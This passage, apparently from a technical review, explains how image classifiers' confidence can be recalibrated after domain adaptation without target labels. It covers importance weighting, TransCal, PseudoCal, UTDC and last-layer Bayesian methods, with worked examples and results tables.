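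Nearly all the benefit comes from the predictions that adaptation had sharpened. The repair depends on CLIP being fairly well calibrated before adaptation. If a source-only network was already overconfident on the target, the repair would only restore that overconfidence.

### Source-free methods that act on confidence

SHOT is a source-free method, and some of its recent successors try to control confidence as they adapt. Rai, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Label Calibration in Source Free Domain Adaptation*, warn that the entropy term can make a model overconfident, particularly when the source data are few or very different from the target. They add a constant $\gamma$ to each exponential in the softmax:

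$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k} + \gamma}{\sum_j \left(e^{z_j} + \gamma\right)}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the logits of 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier dog photograph give 79% confidence instead of 84%. Subtracting 3 from all three would leave the ordinary softmax unchanged but lower this version's confidence to 48%. The network can therefore express uncertainty through the overall level of its logits, but it can also cancel the effect of $\gamma$ by raising all of them, and the entropy term encourages this. Rai and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for classes other than the pseudo-label, which does not limit confidence when the pseudo-label is wrong.

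On a 40-class version of DomainNet, the method reduced average NLL from 0.974 to 0.890 compared with KSHOT, a version of SHOT that uses prior knowledge of which classes are more common. Accuracy also rose, from 79.9% to 82.3%, so the lower NLL does not by itself show better calibration. The method also used a different $\gamma$ for each dataset, chosen by experiment, and a developer without target labels would have no obvious way to choose it.

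Zheng and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting the training signal for each target image, rather than matching confidence to accuracy. Their method, ProCal, adds up the predicted probabilities of the image's nearest neighbours, the original source model and the current model. This helps the network retain what it learnt from the source, and average accuracy on Office-Home reaches 73.8%, two points above SHOT. But ProCal's main loss is the negative dot product of this signal and the network's prediction. If the signal favours dog over cat by 60 to 40, the loss is lowest when the network is 100% confident in dog, whereas NLL with the same signal would be lowest at 60%. Zheng and colleagues derive a balanced solution for the loss, but because the loss is concave, that solution is its maximum. Only the separate diversity term counteracts the push towards 100% confidence, and it depends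 on the average prediction over all images, not on whether each prediction is correct.

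## Recalibrating an adapted classifier without target labels

Developers who adapt a classifier already have unlabelled target images, and can reuse them afterwards to correct its confidence. They can compute the classifier's confidence on these images at any temperature, because this doesn't require the true labels. But without labels, they can't directly measure the accuracy they need to compare it with.

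Developers cannot determine target accuracy from unlabelled images alone. The two eye clinics with different grading rules could have identical photographs. A method that uses only the photographs would then give both clinics the same temperature, even though the network is right more often at one of them. Every method therefore needs an assumption that links target accuracy to something developers can measure. Some methods estimate the accuracy from source images that resemble the target images, and others infer it from the network's outputs on the target images.

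### Weighting the source images

Labelled source images can stand in for target images if each one counts in proportion to how much more common such images are in the target domain. Take any loss $\ell(x, y)$ that has a value for each single image, such as the squared error. Its average over the target domain is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int\!\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,q(y \mid x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int\!\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell]$$

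where $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is the importance weight. The middle step replaces $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$, which is the covariate shift assumption, and multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which requires every kind of target image to occur in the source domain too.

Suppose the images are photographs and line drawings, and the network finds drawings harder.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Accuracy |
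|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 90% |
| Line drawings | 10% | 70% | 7 | 50% |

Source accuracy is 86%. The weighted accuracy, which developers can compute without target labels, is 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.62. This equals the accuracy on the target, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Among 100 source validation images, the ten drawings carry 70% of the total weight, so the estimate rises by 7 percentage points if the network gets one more of them right. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a common measure of this loss of precision. Here it is 100²/500, so the 100 images count as about 20.

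A larger validation set would reduce the noise, but it would not help if the assumption were false. Suppose the target drawings are in a sketchier style and the network classifies only 40% of them correctly. The true target accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. The estimate remains 62% because it uses the accuracy on source drawings, and the lower accuracy on target drawings cannot be detected without labels.

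The identity applies directly to accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, which are averages over single images. ECE instead takes the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so an estimate of target ECE has to weight the images inside each bin before taking the gap.

### CPCS

In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. They usually train a second classifier, on equal numbers of source and target images, to predict which domain an image comes from. If this classifier gives image $x$ a probability $s(x)$ of coming from the source, then by Bayes' rule the image's weight is $(1 - s(x))/s(x)$. In the example, a drawing from the combined set has a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125 of coming from the source, so its weight is 0.875/0.125 = 7.

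Small errors in the domain classifier's probabilities matter most for the images with the largest weights. If the classifier gave drawings a probability of 8% instead of 12.5%, their weight would be 11.5. The same 4.5-point error on photographs would change their weight only from 0.33 to 0.42.

In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) used these weights to build a calibrator that later papers call CPCS. It trains a domain classifier on the network's features, corrects that classifier's confidence with temperature scaling, and then chooses the network's temperature to minimise the weighted squared error on source validation images. Park and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the target calibration error that multiplies the domain classifier's error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. With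 $U = 7$ the factor is 4,096, so the bound guarantees very little unless the domains are close.

To allow for errors in the estimated weights, the derivation also replaces $w(x)$ with $w(x) + \tfrac12$ in the objective. In the example, each photograph would then have weight 5/6 and each drawing 7.5, and the weighted accuracy would be 70%, between the target's 62% and the source's 86%. A temperature fitted with these weights would probably be too low for the target, even if the estimates of $w(x)$ were perfect.

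Weights become very large when the target contains images that rarely occur in the source. To prevent this, CPCS learns an extra layer of features by adversarial training, as in DANN. Park and colleagues tested the method on Office-31 and on digits (handwritten in MNIST and USPS, house numbers in street photographs in SVHN). The table gives the average ECE over ten runs.

| Source → target | Uncorrected | Source temperature | Weights only | Weights and features |
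|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Office-31, camera → product pictures | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weighting worked best from USPS to MNIST, where the domains are similar. It made almost no difference in the last row. On that task, the network with the source temperature was about 96% confident in predictions that were right 30% of the time, and the calibrator had only 74 labelled source images to reweight. Most of the improvement there came from the new features.

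The results also varied a lot between runs on the same data. For the shift from MNIST to SVHN, the full method's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Park and colleagues attribute this to the domain classifier, because the weights it gave the same source images differed greatly across ten runs. Few MNIST digits resemble house numbers, so a bad weight on any of those few can distort the temperature.

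### TransCal

Wang and colleagues designed TransCal for networks that have already been adapted. It keeps the domain classifier, a logistic regression on the adapted features, but chooses the temperature that minimises estimated target ECE. It adds two techniques that make the weighted estimate more stable.

The first is to raise every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights most. In the example of photographs and drawings, after rescaling the weights so that they average 1:

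| $\lambda$ | Drawings' share of the weight | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample from 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 86% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 77% | 61 |
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 20 |

A smaller power makes the estimate steadier but pulls it back towards source accuracy, which is worthwhile if the estimated weights are badly wrong but not if they are right. TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and $T$ together by minimising the estimated calibration error, so $\lambda$ does not have to be set by hand. This criterion is odd because a low estimate of the error is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

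The second device is the control variate, a standard way to reduce noise in a sample average. It uses another quantity whose true average is already known. If the sample average of that quantity comes out too high or too low, the sample must be unrepresentative, and the estimate can be adjusted accordingly:

$$u^* = u - \frac{\text{Cov}(u,t)}{\text{Var}(t)}\,(t - \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the noisy estimate, $t$ is the sample average of the other quantity and $\tau$ is its true average. If $u$ and $t$ have correlation $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$.

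Importance weights suit the role of $t$ because their true average over the source domain is 1. Suppose the 100 validation images happen to include 14 drawings instead of 10, and the network misclassifies both kinds of image at their usual rates. The weighted error rate is then 52%, while the true rate is 38%. The extra drawings also raise the average weight to 1.27. The slope $\text{Cov}(u,t)/\text{Var}(t)$ is 0.52, so the correction subtracts 0.52 × 0.27, or 14 percentage points, and recovers 38%.

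TransCal applies this correction and then a second one based on accuracy on the source images, which should equal mean confidence if the source model is calibrated. Wang and colleagues take the average weight to be 1 even after raising the weights to a power, but this is only approximately true because the power lowers the average. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the average is 0.78.

The results for CDAN on nine Office-Home tasks show what each part contributes.

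| Calibration | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Source temperature | 16.8% |
| CPCS | 19.8% |
| TransCal without control variates | 18.6% |
| TransCal without the power | 14.5% |
| TransCal | 13.5% |
| Oracle temperature | 6.2% |

The control variates matter much more than the power. Without them, TransCal does worse than a temperature fitted on unweighted source images. On average, the full method improves on the source temperature by 3.3 points, but its ECE is still more than twice the oracle's. The results also vary widely between tasks. From art to product pictures, TransCal's ECE was 9.3%, against 17.6% for the source temperature. From clipart to art it was slightly worse than the source temperature (21.7% against 21.2%), and from photographs to product pictures it was worse than no correction (15.6% against 14.5%).

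The gains were larger on VisDA-2017. For MCD, the source temperature lowered ECE only from 25.7% to 23.2%, while TransCal lowered it to 7.8%. For MDD, the source temperature lowered ECE from 30.5% to 29.1%, and TransCal lowered it to 16.1%.

### Why alignment works against weighting

Adaptation makes source and target features similar, which keeps the weights small and their variance low. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the similarity also removes the information that weighting relies on. If alignment were perfect, the domain classifier could not do better than chance, every weight would be 1, and the weighted accuracy would equal the source accuracy.

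This is harmless only if predictions from similar features are equally accurate in both domains. In the one-feature example of dogs and cats, alignment put a tenth of the sketches in the wrong cluster, and target accuracy was 88%. Weighting on that feature would give an estimated target accuracy of 97.7%, the same as the source accuracy. Covariate shift may hold for the images, so that a sketch of a dog is a dog in both domains, but fail for the features, because the network has placed some dogs among the cats.

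Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, looked for this problem in art-to-clipart transfer. They used TransCal's domain classifier to rank the source validation images by similarity to the target images, then split them into five equal groups. Accuracy was about the same in all five, so no weighting of the groups could bring the estimate down to the lower accuracy on clipart.

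An accuracy estimate that is too high leads to a temperature that is too low. In their experiments with a variant of CDAN on nine Office-Home tasks, the oracle temperature averaged 2.86, compared with 1.87 for the source temperature, 1.57 for TransCal and 1.46 for CPCS. When the model was adapted from product pictures to clipart, TransCal's temperature was 0.96, which raises confidence slightly, while the oracle temperature was 3.49. These runs contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, in which TransCal beat the source temperature, but the evidence from the five groups doesn't depend on which set of runs is typical. That evidence comes from a single task, however, and a domain classifier on less closely aligned features might separate easy images from hard ones.

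### Blending target images

Hu and colleagues avoid source images altogether. Their method, PseudoCal, builds a labelled calibration set out of the target images:

1. Run the adapted network on every target image and record the predicted class as a pseudo-label.
2. Pair each image with another that has a different pseudo-label, and blend them pixel by pixel, 65% of the first and 35% of the second.
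3. Label the blend with the pseudo-label of the first image, the dominant one.
4. Run the network on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.

The developers then apply this temperature to the real target images. They need only the network's outputs, so the method also works when the source data are private.

Blending is essential because without it every prediction would match its pseudo-label, and the best temperature would be close to zero. When Hu and colleagues left the images unblended for a CDAN network with 53.0% accuracy, ECE rose from 9.8% to 47.0%, the network's error rate. Blending pairs of images with the same pseudo-label gave an ECE of 25.4%, while blending pairs with different pseudo-labels gave 1.5%, compared with 1.3% for the oracle temperature.

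A blend produces an error when it crosses the decision boundary, because the network's prediction then differs from the blend's label. If the dominant image lies far from the boundary, the blend usually stays on the same side, but if it lies close, the other image can pull the blend across. PseudoCal therefore treats images near a boundary as the ones the network is likely to have misclassified. This is a form of the cluster assumption, which holds that images of one class form a dense group and that good decision boundaries run through the sparse regions between groups.

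The dog and cat example shows why the method can find roughly the right temperature. When the sketches' class means had moved to +1 and −1, the network's logits were twice as large as they should be, so the correct temperature is 2. Suppose that blending two images blends their features in the same proportions, which is only roughly true of real networks. A sketch at 1.5 blended with one at −1 lands at 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.63 and keeps its label. A sketch at 0.4 blended with the same one lands at −0.09 and loses its label. Over all such pairs, about 30% of the blends end up on the wrong side, nearly twice the true error rate of 16%. But blends also lie closer to the boundary than real sketches, so their logits are smaller, which alone would lower the fitted temperature. The two differences nearly cancel, and the fitted temperature is just under 2.

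They don't always cancel. On the photographs in that example, the network is 97.7% accurate and already calibrated, but the same procedure gives a temperature of about 1.7 and leaves it two or three points underconfident. Hu and colleagues report this weakness in real networks, where PseudoCal sometimes raises an ECE that was already low. On one Office-31 domain, it raised ATDOC's ECE from 4.6% to 6.6%.

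The proportions of the blend also affect the temperature. In the example, mixing at 0.55 to 0.45 would give a temperature above 5, and 0.75 to 0.25 would give one below 1.5. Hu and colleagues used 0.65 for every task, after using target labels to find that values between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best on DomainNet and Office-Home. The same value then worked on datasets ranging from office objects to street scenes, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to one dataset.

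The table gives average ECE on Office-Home for three adaptation methods.

| Calibration | ATDOC | BNM | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| Source temperature | 7.7% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| CPCS | 11.8% | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| TransCal | 14.7% | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| PseudoCal | 4.1% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Oracle temperature | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

PseudoCal did best for all three, though it left BNM with an ECE five times the oracle's. BNM rewards confident predictions, which moves target images away from the decision boundaries whether or not the network has classified them correctly. If misclassified images lie deep inside the wrong class, their blends keep their labels and PseudoCal counts them as reliable. This probably explains part of the remaining error. On DomainNet, TransCal gave BNM a slightly lower ECE than PseudoCal (5.9% against 7.1%). However, it raised ATDOC's ECE from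 8.2% to 23.5%, while PseudoCal lowered it to 1.9%.

Unlabelled images cannot confirm that the network's mistakes lie near its decision boundaries. Suppose the network places every wolf sketch in the middle of the dog cluster. It will then classify blends of these sketches as it would blends of real dogs, and PseudoCal will leave it confident that the wolves are dogs.

Hu and colleagues tested the assumption by checking how often the network's predictions for a blend and its dominant image were both right or both wrong. The rate was between 61% and 66% on nine tasks, which they take as support for the method, but this is weak evidence that blends show which individual predictions are correct. On one of those tasks the network was 80% accurate, so assuming that every prediction was correct would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the blends. PseudoCal seems to work because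 the overall mixture of confidence and error is similar for blends and real images, rather than because it identifies particular mistakes.

PseudoCal can work even when most pseudo-labels are wrong. After SHOT adapted a network from ImageNet photographs to sketches, the network's accuracy was 34%, and PseudoCal reduced its ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%. With DINE, which adapts using only a source model's outputs, accuracy on the same task was 22% and ECE fell only from 58.9% to 47.8%. Hu and colleagues warn that PseudoCal may fail when pseudo-labels are close to random.

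When some source classes were missing from the target, a strong form of label shift, PseudoCal lowered ECE on Office-Home from 14.8% to 6.2%, averaged over three adaptation methods, while TransCal lowered it to 11.9%. For a vision transformer adapted with MCC from clipart to sketches, PseudoCal reduced ECE from 11.5% to 3.6% and also improved the Brier score, from 0.567 to 0.555, close to the oracle's 0.552. The Brier score changed little because most of it came from the network's errors, which no temperature can correct.

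### Starting from an estimate of target accuracy

Choosing a temperature by ECE requires only the fraction of predictions that are correct in each bin, not which ones are correct. Penso and Goldberger's method, UTDC, explicitly estimates overall accuracy on the target and uses it to estimate the accuracy in each bin.

It first sorts the labelled source images by confidence into equal-sized bins and computes the accuracy of each. It then multiplies every bin's accuracy by the same ratio:

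$$b_m = \frac{b}{a}\,a_m$$

Here $a$ is the overall source accuracy and $a_m$ the source accuracy in bin $m$, while $b$ and $b_m$ are the corresponding estimates for the target. If overall accuracy is 80% on the source and an estimated 60% on the target, a bin with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 0.90 × 0.60/0.80 = 0.675. UTDC then sorts the target images into the same number of bins by confidence, tries a range of temperatures, and keeps the one that brings mean confidence in each bin closest to this estimated accuracy.

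Suppose two bins have source accuracies of 90% and 70% and estimated target accuracies of 67.5% and 52.5%. A two-class network that is 97% confident on the upper half of the target images and 75% confident on the lower half appears 26 points overconfident on average. A temperature of 4.8 lowers the confidences to about 67% and 56%, and the apparent gap to less than 2 points.

The method depends first of all on the accuracy estimate. Penso and Goldberger tried three existing ways to get one:

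- A regression method makes 50 altered copies of the source validation set by cropping, flipping, blurring and so on. The labels still apply to the copies, so it can measure accuracy on each. It fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from a copy's statistical distance to the original, and reads off the value for the target.
- Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) finds the threshold that puts a fraction of source images above it equal to source accuracy. The fraction of target images above the same threshold is the estimate.
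- Projection Norm trains a new network on the target pseudo-labels and measures how far its weights end up from those of the original.

On Office-Home, the regression method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.1 for ATC and 6.3 for Projection Norm. UTDC moves mean confidence towards the estimated accuracy, so a 5-point overestimate leaves the network about 5 points overconfident.

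The table averages three adaptation methods (DANN and variants of DANN and CDAN) over nine Office-Home tasks, using equal-mass bins for the ECE.

| Calibration | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| Source temperature | 15.3% |
| CPCS | 23.2% |
| TransCal | 25.7% |
| UTDC, estimated target accuracy | 8.7% |
| UTDC, true target accuracy | 6.2% |
| Oracle temperature | 3.5% |

The last three rows show that estimating the accuracy adds about 2.5 points of error, and that spreading it over the bins with a single ratio adds another 2.7. For the CDAN variant, UTDC reduced the Brier score from 0.74 to 0.62. The source temperature gave 0.65 and the oracle 0.61.

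Using a single ratio means assuming that accuracy falls by the same proportion at every level of confidence. Penso and Goldberger support this assumption by comparing accuracy per bin in the two domains on the transfer from clipart to product pictures. Developers without target labels can't make that comparison. In the example above, if accuracy fell only a little for confident predictions but sharply for uncertain ones, the true accuracies might be 80% and 40%, which still average 60%. The temperature of 4.8 would then leave a real gap of about 14 points, while the estimated gap would stay below 2.

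Something like this seems to have happened when DANN adapted a network from product pictures to ordinary photographs. ECE was 15.9% without correction and 10.9% with the source temperature. UTDC raised it to 18.6%. Even when given the true target accuracy, UTDC only lowered ECE to 12.6%, while the oracle temperature lowered it to 1.2%. A good estimate of overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee a good temperature.

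Estimating target accuracy also requires an assumption. The regression method assumes that accuracy falls with distance for real targets as it does for altered source images. ATC assumes that confidence above the threshold is equally good evidence of a correct prediction in both domains. Adaptation can make ATC's assumption false. If alignment gives target images the same distribution of confidence as source images, the same fraction lies above the threshold, and ATC returns source accuracy however many target images the network has misclassified. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes UTDC, Penso (2025) observes that earlier calibrators for adapted networks often fail when the gap between domains is large. Accuracy estimates that rely on alignment or confidence could also fail in those cases.

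### Matching the domains at each level of confidence

The methods so far adjust a finished network. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, change its training instead, starting from a condition for when covariate shift leaves calibration unharmed. Let $S$ be the list of probabilities the network gives an image. The frequency of class $k$ among images with the same $S$ is the average of their true class probabilities, $P(Y_k = 1 \mid X)$. Under covariate shift those probabilities are the same in both domains, so the frequencies match exactly when

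$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim p(X \mid S)}\left[P(Y_k = 1 \mid X)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q(X \mid S)}\left[P(Y_k = 1 \mid X)\right]$$

It is enough that images with the same predicted probabilities are equally hard on average in both domains, even if the images and their features differ. For example, the wildlife classifier's 80% predictions were split evenly between daylight shots, of which 95% were correct, and night shots, of which 65% were correct. If a new site has the same even split at that confidence, accuracy there is still 80%. If all the shots at that confidence are night shots, accuracy falls to 65% and the condition fails.

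When the condition holds, the network is as well calibrated on target images as on source images, but it may be poorly calibrated on both. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a network assigns a class a probability of 75% in both domains when its true frequency is 50%. The calibration error is 25 points before and after the shift, so developers still have to calibrate the network on source images.

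The expectation consistency loss is the average difference between the two sides of the equation, weighted by how often each $S$ occurs on the target. The true class probabilities are unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate them with a second output layer, trained on the same features with source labels. They group images with similar predicted probabilities, compare the second layer's average outputs for source and target in each group, and add the difference to the ordinary training loss. A small batch contains too few images for reliable averages, so they keep a running average for each group and update it with every batch.

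Unlike weighting, this approach doesn't involve the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which can grow without limit, and can calibrate the probabilities of all classes instead of only the predicted one. Dong and colleagues also prove that estimating the loss takes about as many images as estimating ECE with bins.

The second output layer can't be verified at the new site because it was trained without target labels, and good values on source images show only that it is right for source images. If it has learnt that night shots are harder, it will give the night-time group about 65%, and the loss will push the network to treat those images differently. But it uses the same features as the classifier. If those features don't distinguish night from day, the second layer will give both groups 80%, the loss will be zero, and the network will stay 15 points overconfident at the new site.

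### When class frequencies change

Covariate shift is the wrong assumption for the camera-trap sites where deer and boar look the same but occur in different proportions. Label shift has its own version of importance weighting. Since $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$, the weight of an image depends only on its class:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

There is now only one weight per class, which is much easier to estimate than one per image. A common method estimates these weights using the classifier's error rates on the source. Suppose deer and boar are equally common in the source data, and the classifier labels 90% of deer and 20% of boar as deer. At the new site it labels 27% of animals as deer. If the true proportion of deer there is $r$, then $0.9r + 0.2(1 - r) = 0.27$, which gives $r = 0.1$. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for deer and 0.9/0.5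 = 1.8 for boar.

*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) uses class weights of this kind to calibrate without target labels. It estimates the weights from the network's predictions on unlabelled target images, reweights the labelled source images by class, and uses the reweighted images to estimate class-wise calibration error on the target. It then chooses the temperature that minimises this estimate.

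The method assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, and the predictions alone may not show when this is false. Suppose the new site is darker and the classifier recognises only 60% of deer there, but still labels 20% of boar as deer, as before. If half the animals are deer, it labels 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of them as deer. The equation above then gives $r = 0.29$, so the method would underestimate how common deer are because they are harder to see. A well-lit site with 29% deer would produce the same predictions.

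Even with the right weights, a temperature changes the classifier's confidence but not its predictions. The blurred shape that had an 80% probability of being a deer on the source cameras should have a 31% probability where boar outnumber deer nine to one. Dividing the logits by a larger temperature can lower the 80% towards 50%, but never below it. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the class weights and rescaling them to add up to one gives 31% and changes the prediction to boar. Developers who are confident that only the class frequencies have changed can use this method to correct both the predictions and the confidence.

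## How last-layer Bayesian methods set confidence

A last-layer Bayesian method estimates how precisely the source images determined the last layer's weights, and it lowers confidence on images whose predictions depend on poorly determined weights. This helps under shift only if the network's wrong predictions are also the ones that depend on those weights.

### From trained weights to a posterior

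By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. Most training includes weight decay, which amounts to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and some variance $\gamma^2$. Ordinary training therefore already finds the peak of the posterior, because it minimises

$$L(w) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\gamma^2}$$

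The Laplace approximation, which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, present as a cheap way to make trained networks Bayesian, adds an estimate of how wide that peak is. At the trained weights $w^*$ the slope of the loss is zero, so nearby the loss is roughly

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)$$

where $H$ is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L}$, so this approximation makes it a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small.

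With two classes, only the difference between their logits matters, so a single vector $w$ is enough and the logit is $w^\top h(x)$. The curvature is then

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, h_n h_n^\top$$

where $h_n$ holds the features of training image $n$ and $p_n$ is its predicted probability. Each training image narrows the posterior in the direction of its own features. The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ is 0.25 for an image at 50% confidence and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so images near the decision boundary count most.

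Developers can compute all this after training, with one pass over the source images, but the covariance matrix can be too large to use in full. A last layer with 2,048 features and the 345 classes of DomainNet has about 700,000 weights, so their full covariance matrix would have about 500 billion entries. Daxberger and colleagues recommend approximating the curvature by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the features and one for the classes, which here need only about 4.3 million entries. Keeping just the diagonal would need even fewer, but it performed much worse in their tests. They also found that a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer usually worked better than one of every layer of a trained network, which tended to underfit.

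### From variance to confidence

For a new image, the uncertainty in the weights becomes uncertainty in the logit. If $w$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean $\mu = w^{*\top} h(x)$ and variance

$$v(x) = h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)$$

The method then averages the predicted probability over this range of logits. One way is to draw many logits at random, convert each to a probability and take the mean. With two classes there is also a shortcut, the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic function with a similar curve whose average has a simple formula:

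$$p(\text{dog} \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Take three images that all have a mean logit of 3.

| Variance of the logit | The formula divides the logit by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 0.73 |

With a variance of 20, the logit's standard deviation is about 4.5, so about a quarter of the plausible weight settings would give a logit below zero and predict a cat. This is why the average is so much less confident.

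The divisor acts as a temperature that differs between images. Temperature scaling with $T = 2.98$ would also lower the third image's confidence to 73%, but it would lower the other two to 73% as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show this difference on a two-dimensional toy problem in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. The last-layer Laplace approximation was confident near the training points and uncertain far from them, while temperature scaling stayed overconfident far away.

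Like temperature scaling, the division never changes the predicted class when there are only two classes. With more classes, averaging can change the prediction because the variance may differ between classes.

### What the prior controls

Suppose one of the features responds to bare ink outlines and was zero in every source photograph. The photographs add no curvature for that feature's weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Weight decay has set its mean to zero, and its variance is still $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma^2 = 5$ and a sketch gives the feature a value of 2, the feature leaves the sketch's mean logit unchanged but adds $5 \times 2^2 = 20$ to its variance. A sketch with a mean logit of 3 and no other uncertainty would then get 73% confidence instead of 95%, which is the kind of reduction the method is meant to produce.

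The prior variance $\gamma^2$ therefore controls how much confidence drops when an image has features that the source images did not cover. Kristiadi and colleagues prove for two-class networks that confidence falls as $\gamma^2$ grows and returns to the ordinary network's confidence as $\gamma^2$ approaches zero. A very large $\gamma^2$ would lower confidence on unfamiliar images, but it would also make the network underconfident on source images, since these too have some features that training covered sparsely.

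Developers usually choose $\gamma^2$ after training. They can try several values and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out source images, much as they would choose a temperature. They can also use only the training images and maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The marginal likelihood is low if $\gamma^2$ is very small, because the prior then rules out weights that fit the labels, or very large, because the prior then covers so many weights that few of them fit. Daxberger and colleagues' software maximises the marginal likelihood by default.

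Neither procedure uses any information about the target. The held-out source images rarely activate the outline feature, so they provide little evidence about how much variance a sketch should have. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, also object that a single number allows only a very limited form of calibration. They add hidden units with outgoing weights of zero to the trained network, so the units don't affect its outputs but do change the curvature, and therefore the variance. Developers train these units to give high uncertainty on a set of outlier images and low uncertainty on source images. The result then depends on which outliers the developers pick, as it does when they add texture photographs to temperature scaling.

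### Variational last layers

The Laplace approximation takes the features as ordinary training left them. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead learn the features and the posterior together. They give the weights of each class $k$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar w_k$ and covariance $S_k$, and adjust both by gradient descent along with the rest of the network. Leaving out an optional noise term, the last layer's part of the objective to maximise is

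$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\bar w_{y_n}^\top h_n - \log\sum_k e^{\,\bar w_k^\top h_n + \frac{1}{2} h_n^\top S_k h_n}\right] - \frac{1}{N}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Without the terms in $S_k$, the bracket would be the usual log-probability of the true class. The variance makes the sum inside the logarithm larger, so any uncertainty about a training image's logits lowers the objective. If all classes have the same logit variance $v$, the penalty is exactly $v/2$. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learnt distribution $q$ has moved from the prior $p$ and keeps the variances from shrinking to zero. Because of the factor $1/N$, this term matters less as the training set grows.

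With the features held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $S_k$ to zero gives a formula close to Laplace's:

$$S_k^{-1} = \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I + \sum_n \tilde p_{nk}\, h_n h_n^\top$$

Here $\tilde p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $n$, with the variance terms included. In the variational layer, a photograph that the network labels "dog" with 99.9% confidence adds almost all of $h_n h_n^\top$ to the precision of the dog weights. Under the Laplace approximation, it adds about a thousandth of that. With the same prior and features, the variational layer's weights will therefore tend to be less uncertain. The difference comes from the variational objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood that Harrison and colleagues note is not tight.

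To predict, the network computes the features once and samples only the last layer, so it needs little extra computation. Developers can also train an ordinary network first, freeze its features and then fit the variational layer.

In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) criticise variational last layers for capturing uncertainty only in the final linear step. Such a classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. Their method puts the distribution on a full layer with a non-linear activation, and they report a calibration error on CIFAR-100 about 35% lower than the next best method they tested. The method still depends on the features from the layers below, unless those layers are Bayesian too.

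### Gaussian-process heads

In a linear last layer, the mean logit grows with an image's distance from the decision boundary, and the variance has to grow fast enough to offset it. A Gaussian process avoids this problem by modelling the logit as a smooth function over the feature space, so a training image provides information about nearby points but almost none about distant ones. Far from all the training images, the mean logit returns to zero and the variance to its prior value.

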